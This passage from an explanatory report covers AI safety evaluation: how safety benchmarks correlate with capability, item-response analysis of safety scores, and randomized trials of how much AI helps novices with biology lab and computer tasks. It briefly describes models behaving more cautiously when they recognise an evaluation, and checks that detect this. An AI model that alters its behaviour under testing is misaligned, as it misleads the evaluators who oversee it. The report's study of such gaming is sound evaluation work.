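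The clearest problem is with BBQ-accuracy, the share of right answers on the BBQ test of social bias. It correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

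Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this result is limited because they did not first remove the general ability that influences scores on most tests, as the 2024 method would allow. BBQ-accuracy could therefore contain some real information about bias as well as a large component of ability. They also found more broadly that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlate more with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, but the average margin was only 0.04.

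Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, benchmarks with the same format (multiple choice, exact match, or grading by another AI model) ranked models more alike than benchmarks that tested the same concept. Similarly, gender bias and race bias scores from one benchmark agreed far more closely than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

This complicates the 2024 correlations. Several of the safety tests that correlated most strongly with capability were multiple choice, like many of the capability tests, while in the jailbreak tests models wrote free answers. Format could explain some of the difference in correlation, but it cannot explain all of it, because MT-Bench, which uses an AI judge to grade free answers, still had a 78.7% correlation with capability.

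Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on those released from that month on. Eight of nine main results held in both groups, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 to 0.38. Averages over hundreds of benchmark pairs are evidently much more stable than the single correlations that Wang and colleagues saw appear and disappear.

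### Whether safety can be a single scale

A capability score works because models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the rest. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked whether the same is true of safety. Two of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute. They used item response theory, which examiners use to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the probability that a model gives the answer that a benchmark rewards is

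P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Fitting this equation to thousands of answers gives each model one ability estimate per benchmark, and the team then looked for common factors behind the estimates.

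One re-examination used eight safety benchmarks and had complete results for 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

The evidence that there is more than one factor is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly three. Different statistical criteria favored two or three factors, and the study presents "at least two" as its robust conclusion. The factor names are also imprecise. For example, Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, ended up in the truthfulness group. The study included no capability tests, so it cannot show whether any of these factors simply measures general ability. The 2024 results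 for TruthfulQA make that a real possibility for the truthfulness factor.

Refusal strictness is the biggest obstacle to a single safety score. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Desai and colleagues found the same pattern across a larger set of refusal tests, with a correlation of −0.42.

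Averaging such tests allows another version of the constant-answer exploit. The suite has five tests of refusing harmful requests and one dedicated test of answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would average 83% on those six, beating a model that scored 80% on each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that any combined score reflects a judgment about how much each kind of failure matters, and they want evaluators to justify the weights.

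In principle, those weights could come from expected harm. Refusing an attacker lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while refusing a security engineer may raise it, so the right balance depends on who is asking and how much each answer would help them. The benchmarks include neither, so they can show that one model refuses more than another, but not whether the extra refusals prevent more harm than they cause.

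Averages can also hide a dangerous weakness. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gives average scores from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but none of the six best models responded safely more than half the time on privacy and impersonation. A regulator worried about voice-cloning fraud would care more about the scores in that category than about the average.

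### Manipulation and disclosure

As with the 2024 correlations, an interested party could choose the scoring rule or panel of models that gives the sign it wants, and it could also choose a benchmark with the label it wants. Using only accurate figures, a company could report specificity to present R-Judge as independent of capability, or F1 to claim credit for safety gains that come with capability.

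The model can also distort the result by behaving more cautiously when it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by instructing models to be as careful as possible during an evaluation. One of their checks looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It caught 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout, and it wrongly flags 10% of honest models. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate raised detection to 94–97% for every type of caution they simulated. Nobody has shown that either check works on a model trained to evade it.

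Results can also change innocently, because companies sometimes alter a hosted model without changing its name. One service's TruthfulQA answers received different grades on 33.6% of questions after two months, compared with 2.0% when the researchers simply repeated the test. A correlation based on that service might not hold if measured again.

Ren and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capability. It is unclear whether AI companies now do this for the safety scores they report. The general trend in disclosure is discouraging. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the models they test, cites a drop in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to 40, though the index does not track whether companies publish these correlations.

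The practice at least takes less computing now, because Desai and colleagues released every model's answers from tests that used about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. A benchmark developer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings. A published correlation would still mean little unless the developer had fixed the panel of models and the scoring rule beforehand. Wang and colleagues wrote down their plans before each round of testing, but they describe all their analyses as exploratory because nobody independently dated the notes and they planned later rounds after seeing earlier results.

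## A randomized laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Benchmarks test an AI model on its own, so they cannot show how much its help improves people's performance. By early 2025 this gap mattered in biology. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such help would enable a beginner to succeed at laboratory work.

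*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers gave half of them AI models as well as the internet, then counted how many completed tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind.

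### How the trial worked

The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to the internet group and 77 to the AI group.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked this group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These models may therefore have helped novices more than the public versions would have.

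The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main endpoint, the result the researchers chose in advance as the principal test, was completing all three core tasks.

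Hong and colleagues publicly registered the trial's design before participants began. They later registered a detailed analysis plan, before learning who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples also did not know who was in which group, so their expectations could not affect their judgments. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

### What the trial found

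Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
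| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The strongest evidence was for growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

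DNA assembly explains why the AI group still did slightly worse on the main endpoint. Of the fourteen people in the AI group who produced the virus, only four completed all three core tasks, compared with five of nine in the internet group.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at every step of a task.

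### What nine successes can show

Suppose that AI made no difference, so the nine people who finished all three core tasks would have done so in either group. Random assignment would then put at least four of them in the AI group, as it did in the trial, about 76% of the time. That is the meaning of the P value of 0.759, which is not the probability that AI made no difference. For a significant result, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the AI group.

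Chance could also have hidden a real effect. Active Site notes that "one or two lucky participants" can swing a result this small. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, ranges from AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters to more than doubling it. If the internet group still had five successes, the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, to show a significant benefit.

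The trial was this imprecise because novices found the tasks much harder than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would detect 90% of the time. Outside forecasters were less optimistic but still predicted 12% and 27%. After seeing that the internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, the researchers recalculated the trial's power. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

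A trial needs many more people when success is rare. By the standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Detecting a 40% relative increase from the same rate would take about 1,300 per group.

"No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary if readers take it to mean "no uplift". The trial is more informative about absolute success rates. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in the internet group's favor to 7 points in the AI group's favor, which rules out the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. Readers can be fairly confident that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of novices to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, but the models may still have doubled a small chance of success.

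### The pooled estimate

To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about what effects are plausible and updates them with the data. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.3 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

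This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the analysis after the low completion rates were apparent, although three alternative versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. The estimate also depends on the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. The most precise data come from handling liquids and growing cells, where many people succeeded, so the estimated effect on hard tasks is based partly on the effect on easier ones.

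The paper calls the likely uplift "modest", which is a reasonable description for a laboratory skill, but even a modest multiplier can matter when the harm is very large. If nothing else changed, multiplying an attacker's chance of success by 1.4 would raise expected harm by 40%.

### Dropout and skill in using AI

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the AI group. The main analysis counts them as having failed any task they did not complete, which keeps the two groups as random assignment created them. Leaving them out barely changed the main result. With them excluded, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy, because having AI may have influenced who stayed. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks,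 which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck.

The trial measured the combined effect of the models and the participants' ability to use them. Everyone took a four-hour course on AI models before random assignment, and the AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of that group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. More use did not clearly lead to more success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group considered the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

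More practiced users might have gained more, and METR warns that trials like this could underestimate what a model can do in the real world. Participants scored about 115 on a reasoning test where the average is 100. People with higher scores did better at growing cells, so the general public might have done worse than either group. The effect on the difference between the groups is less clear, because the researchers found no sign that AI helped strong reasoners more than weak ones.

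### From a laboratory task to real-world harm

The trial helps estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the expected-harm formula N × P × h, but it tested only some of the steps in an attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers separated the tasks and simplified some of them, especially DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that participants could have carried out a whole project independently.

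A determined attacker might work for many months, perhaps with a team, whereas the trial's volunteers had 156 hours and worked alone. This suggests that the trial's success rates are too low for such an attacker, but the steps the trial left out suggest that they are too high. Neither difference shows whether AI's relative contribution would be larger or smaller in a real case.

The trial cannot show whether AI leads more people to make an attempt, which would raise N, or whether earlier detection and better vaccines limit the damage, which would lower h. Forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would correspond to only about a doubling of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.

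The trial also did not measure the benefits of these skills, which biologists need to develop treatments. So even a large uplift in a later trial would not by itself show whether AI raises or reduces risk.

### What a trial costs, and how quickly it goes out of date

In METR's lessons from the trial, a researcher who helped run it puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The total is comparable to the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Four people also worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. The researcher considers staff a greater obstacle than money, particularly people who can organize a complicated study. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million, but the cost per person would fall because many of the costs are fixed.

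AI companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which is too soon to run an eight-week trial first. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and the researchers added two, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The result therefore describes a changing mixture of models and cannot be attributed to any one of them. Hong and colleagues published the paper on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

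METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies can run on every model. This plan depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem after release. A company can do that for a model offered only through its own service, but not for a downloadable one. Even for a hosted model, safeguards take months to develop, so METR wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

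METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a quicker design. In a pilot, people worked for eight hours on the same programming problem with one of two randomly assigned models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of those with Opus 4.6. A trial like this can keep up with new releases much more easily, but it measures the gain over an older model instead of the gain over no AI, so it has the same weakness as judging each release only against the previous one. Laboratory work that depends on cells growing for days would also be difficult to fit into eight hours.

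METR also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, since AI might do the most damage by helping skilled teams design something new. These trials will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself could be dangerous.

### Models released since the trial

The most useful evidence about newer models comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial's DNA assembly task. The original paper recorded 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

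The notebooks suggested a different explanation. Many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. In their final attempt, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave bad advice on such choices and made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

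That prediction is plausible, though 41% may overstate how well the others would have done, because the 29 who made the right choices may also have been better at the practical work. If 2026 models had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12. In the internet group, 18% completed it. This is a generous estimate for one task, and participants would still have had to complete the other two.

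No randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the Active Site trial for evidence about laboratory tasks. Newer work mostly tests the models themselves. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests how well AI interprets experimental data, while *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests planning but not results at the bench. These benchmarks give some reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but they don't estimate how much. Active Site has said it intends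 to repeat its trial.

### How someone could manipulate a trial

A company could use this trial to report that AI users did no better at completing the core tasks (5.2% against 6.6%), while a campaigner could use the same data to report that AI significantly improved novices' ability to grow cells (80% against 63%, excluding people who missed too many sessions). Preregistration makes such selective reporting harder because anyone can check which endpoint the researchers chose beforehand. Hong and colleagues named their endpoint in advance and published the results for the others too.

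After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the passing standard for producing virus to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to meet it. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favor either group. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but no authority over the design.

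Preregistration does not prevent someone from choosing a design that favors a particular result. The simplest ways to get a reassuring result are to recruit too few people or to set tasks so hard that almost everyone fails. Very easy tasks also hide differences. A time limit can exaggerate a difference or hide it. In this trial, half of the AI group had grown the cells by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, so a shorter trial could have made an advantage in speed look like an advantage in ability. If the limit were too short for anyone to finish the core tasks, both groups would score zero.

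A developer could also test last year's model, recruit people who rarely use AI, or leave the safeguards on and present the result as the model's full capability. Someone who wanted an alarming result could choose skilled AI users and remove the safeguards without saying so. Regulators who rely on trials could reduce these risks by specifying the model version, the safeguards, the training and the smallest uplift the trial must be able to detect. For the last requirement, they would need a realistic estimate of how often novices succeed without AI. The 6.6% from this trial, although uncertain, is a starting point.

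## Why other uplift studies give different answers

Novices in the Active Site trial gained no clear benefit from AI at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems. By mid-2026, roughly eleven controlled trials had tested AI help in biology, with results ranging from a slight disadvantage to a large gain. The trials differ in who took part, what they had to do, which models they used and how the researchers measured success.

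### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from eight biosecurity-related benchmarks. Six consisted of written or multiple-choice questions, and two required programming. Participants without AI could search the web. The others could also use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

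Participants were right about 5% of the time with the internet alone and over 17% of the time with AI. The paper's headline is that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, about 3.5 times the original. The distinction matters more when success is common, because a rise from 50% to 80% also quadruples the odds but multiplies accuracy by only 1.6.

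On a test of troubleshooting in virology, AI users scored 27.7%, more than five times the 5.1% scored by people without AI. The ratio is large partly because the baseline was low. Participants had to pick every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, so people without AI did little better than guessing.

AI gave no advantage on the longest task, where participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone received the key scientific paper for that task and no longer needed to search for information, which is where AI had helped. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer. If the explanation is right, AI may be much less useful to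 an attacker who already has the right documents.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the result does not show that AI made novices as capable as experts. The models also usually did better alone than with a novice. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but a few participants had found some of its questions online.

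AI users were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. Most AI users (89.6%) gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked on the six written benchmarks, which contained 206 questions. Each person alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare that person's results under both conditions. This gives a fairly precise estimate of how much AI helped those ten people, but it is less certain that other novices would gain as much. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one each.

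### Answering, planning and doing

Other trials asked people to write plans or carry out laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), teams of researchers played terrorists. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), biologists and students wrote answers to research tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic used the outcome in its *System card* (2025).

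All five trials compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answer questions or write code, up to 13 hours | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Get bacteria to make a protein, three days | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
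| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three researchers | Plan a biological attack, up to 80 hours each | Plans 0.22 points worse with AI on a 9-point scale; not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Five written tasks, up to 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale; not significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, up to two days | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift |

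The apparently large gain in the Los Alamos result could be due to chance, which would put at least three of the four people who succeeded at the first attempt in the AI group 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference. The numbers for the second attempt are unreliable because Romero-Severson and colleagues describe one more success in the internet group, which would bring its total to two, but give that total as three.

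The pilot is more useful for showing how AI can fail in laboratory work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) points out that a confident mistake of this kind can waste hours in a laboratory. The same mistake on a written test would make only one answer wrong, which is a plausible reason why AI helped so much more in the computer study than in the Active Site trial.

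Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials use tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. If a task is too easy, they suggest adding obstacles such as mislabeled samples, which the internet group might find hard to diagnose. Such a trial would be more likely to detect uplift, but someone could also exaggerate the uplift by choosing obstacles that AI is good at solving.

### Participants, models and measures

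Differences between people can easily exceed the effect of AI. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to the twelve in their main comparison, and two of these worked on the same scenario with the same model as one of the original teams. The original team scored 3.24. Of the two added teams, the one with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI scored 1.25, and the one skilled at getting around AI safeguards scored 5.24. The 5.24 is probably somewhat too high, because that team's plan skipped a group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's skill with AI contributed little, so its members seem to have done well by reading scientific papers carefully.

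With so much variation, twelve teams were too few to show whether AI helped. The published scores imply a 95% interval for AI's effect of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Every plan in the main comparison scored between "untenable" and "problematic". Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI results were conclusive and that both were more useful as a guide to designing later studies.

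The trials also used different models, with different safeguards. The RAND teams used models from summer 2023, and one of the two refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the ordinary version. The biologists' larger gain may therefore be due to the model, their expertise or both.

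The studies measure success in different ways. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for biology and operations by multiplying them and taking the square root. One team scored 1.25 and 4.50, for a combined 2.37, whereas a simple average would have been 2.88. This method makes sense for an attack that fails if either part fails, but it means AI could improve one part considerably without changing the combined score much. OpenAI measured completeness as well as accuracy, and acknowledges that AI may have raised the completeness scores simply because models write long answers.

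### Whether to test novices or experts

One objection to testing novices is that experts will benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. If so, researchers who test only novices will detect the risk late. Some past attackers were not novices. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Mouton and colleagues attribute one of the cult's failures to its poor understanding of the bacterium it was using, the kind of gap in knowledge that AI might fill.

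The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained people for every biologist, and the two groups are equally likely to want to cause mass harm, so there are 1,000 novice attackers for each trained one. If AI doubles each novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, it adds 0.001 expected successful attacks across the 1,000 novices. If it raises the biologist's chance from 1% to 1.4%, it adds 0.004, four times as much, despite the smaller relative uplift. But if each novice's chance had doubled from one in 100,000, AI would add 0.01 expected successful attacks among the novices, more than it adds for the biologist.

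The dispute therefore depends on how often each group would succeed at a complete attack without AI, which nobody has measured. The objection is more convincing as a point about early warning. Testing people with some training would be a better way to learn when a model is becoming dangerous, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

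No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts do laboratory work. Experts vary so much that two randomly chosen groups may not be comparable unless they are large. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it. Half the experts would need to start with AI and half without it, because people tend to improve with practice and this could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of AI.

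### From trials to verdicts

Developers use uplift trials to help decide what safeguards a model needs, and they explain their reasoning in a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting a human uplift trial, though it did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial. Anthropic's cards therefore show most clearly how trial results inform decisions about safeguards.

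Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025. Its 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

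Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview appears to have helped more, but participants made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so chance or differences between participants may shift an average by a whole error. Anthropic also considered expert judgment. *CB Threat Models*, from the same website, lists the model's weaknesses as needlessly complicated designs and difficulty telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

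Anthropic assesses some models by comparing them with a stronger one. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low. This approach is sensible and saves time, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

Anthropic became less confident that its models fell short of CB-2 as they improved. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card still concluded that its best model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had tightened safeguards in 2025 because of doubt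 alone, but in 2026 it accepted more doubt about the higher threshold while keeping biological safeguards on the public version of the model.

Outside checks on these verdicts are limited. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and its successor (February 2026) list tests for biological risk with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Anthropic ran most of the tests for Mythos 5.1 itself. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2. It objects that the verdict may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. It also estimates that, on one automated test, the people who set the human baseline had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the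 model look weaker than it is.

The reviewers want a third party to examine the unpublished evidence, as the nonprofit SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report. That would help with the main weakness of these verdicts, that the company selling the model also chooses the tests and graders and decides what the threshold means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

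### Help for defenders

None of these biology trials measured how much AI helps defenders. Some controlled evidence on that comes from security operations centers, where analysts check warnings of possible cyberattacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft system that sorts emails reported as phishing and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the system's warnings.

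Microsoft sells this system and ran the trial, and the "up to 6.5" figure is the best result, not the average. Part of the gain came from moving the most likely attacks to the front of the queue, which helps when analysts run out of time but would matter less if they eventually checked every email. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) cites earlier randomized trials of Microsoft's Copilot for Security.

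*ContextBuddy* (2025) tests an AI assistant that suggests which information to look at when checking an alert. In its user study, non-experts became 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster, but analysts occasionally accepted a bad suggestion and made a worse decision than they would have alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a fourteen-month study in which 10 to 20 student analysts at a university's security center used an AI companion on real cases. The researchers did not randomly assign the tool, so the study cannot separate its effect from other changes. The study found that analysts rely on knowledge of their own organization's systems and users, so gains measured on standard test cases might not carry over to daily work.

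OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving trusted defenders access to the company's models, speeding up medical countermeasures, and improving early warning and diagnosis. OpenAI also promises to measure the impact, which would be a useful counterpart to its trial of how much AI helps attackers.

Subtracting the defenders' gains from the attackers' would not show whether AI raises or reduces risk, because the trials measure different things. Bono counted phishing emails, while Mouton and colleagues scored plans for biological attacks. Even if the gains were equal, they might not cancel. Mouton and colleagues put the cost of recreating a virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000 and the cost of developing a vaccine at over $1 billion. If AI halved both costs, developing the vaccine could still cost 10,000 times as much as recreating the virus.

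A better trial would randomly give AI to attackers, to defenders, to both or to neither. Suppose 4% of test phishing emails fool their targets when neither side has AI, 6% when only the attackers have it, 2% when only the defenders do, and 3% when both do. A trial of attackers alone would show a 50% increase in the success rate, although giving AI to both sides cuts it by a quarter. Researchers could run this experiment safely with harmless emails and repeat it as the models improve. A similar trial in biology would be much harder, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than checking an email and no trial can include a real outbreak.

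## Expert panels inside a model of cyberattacks

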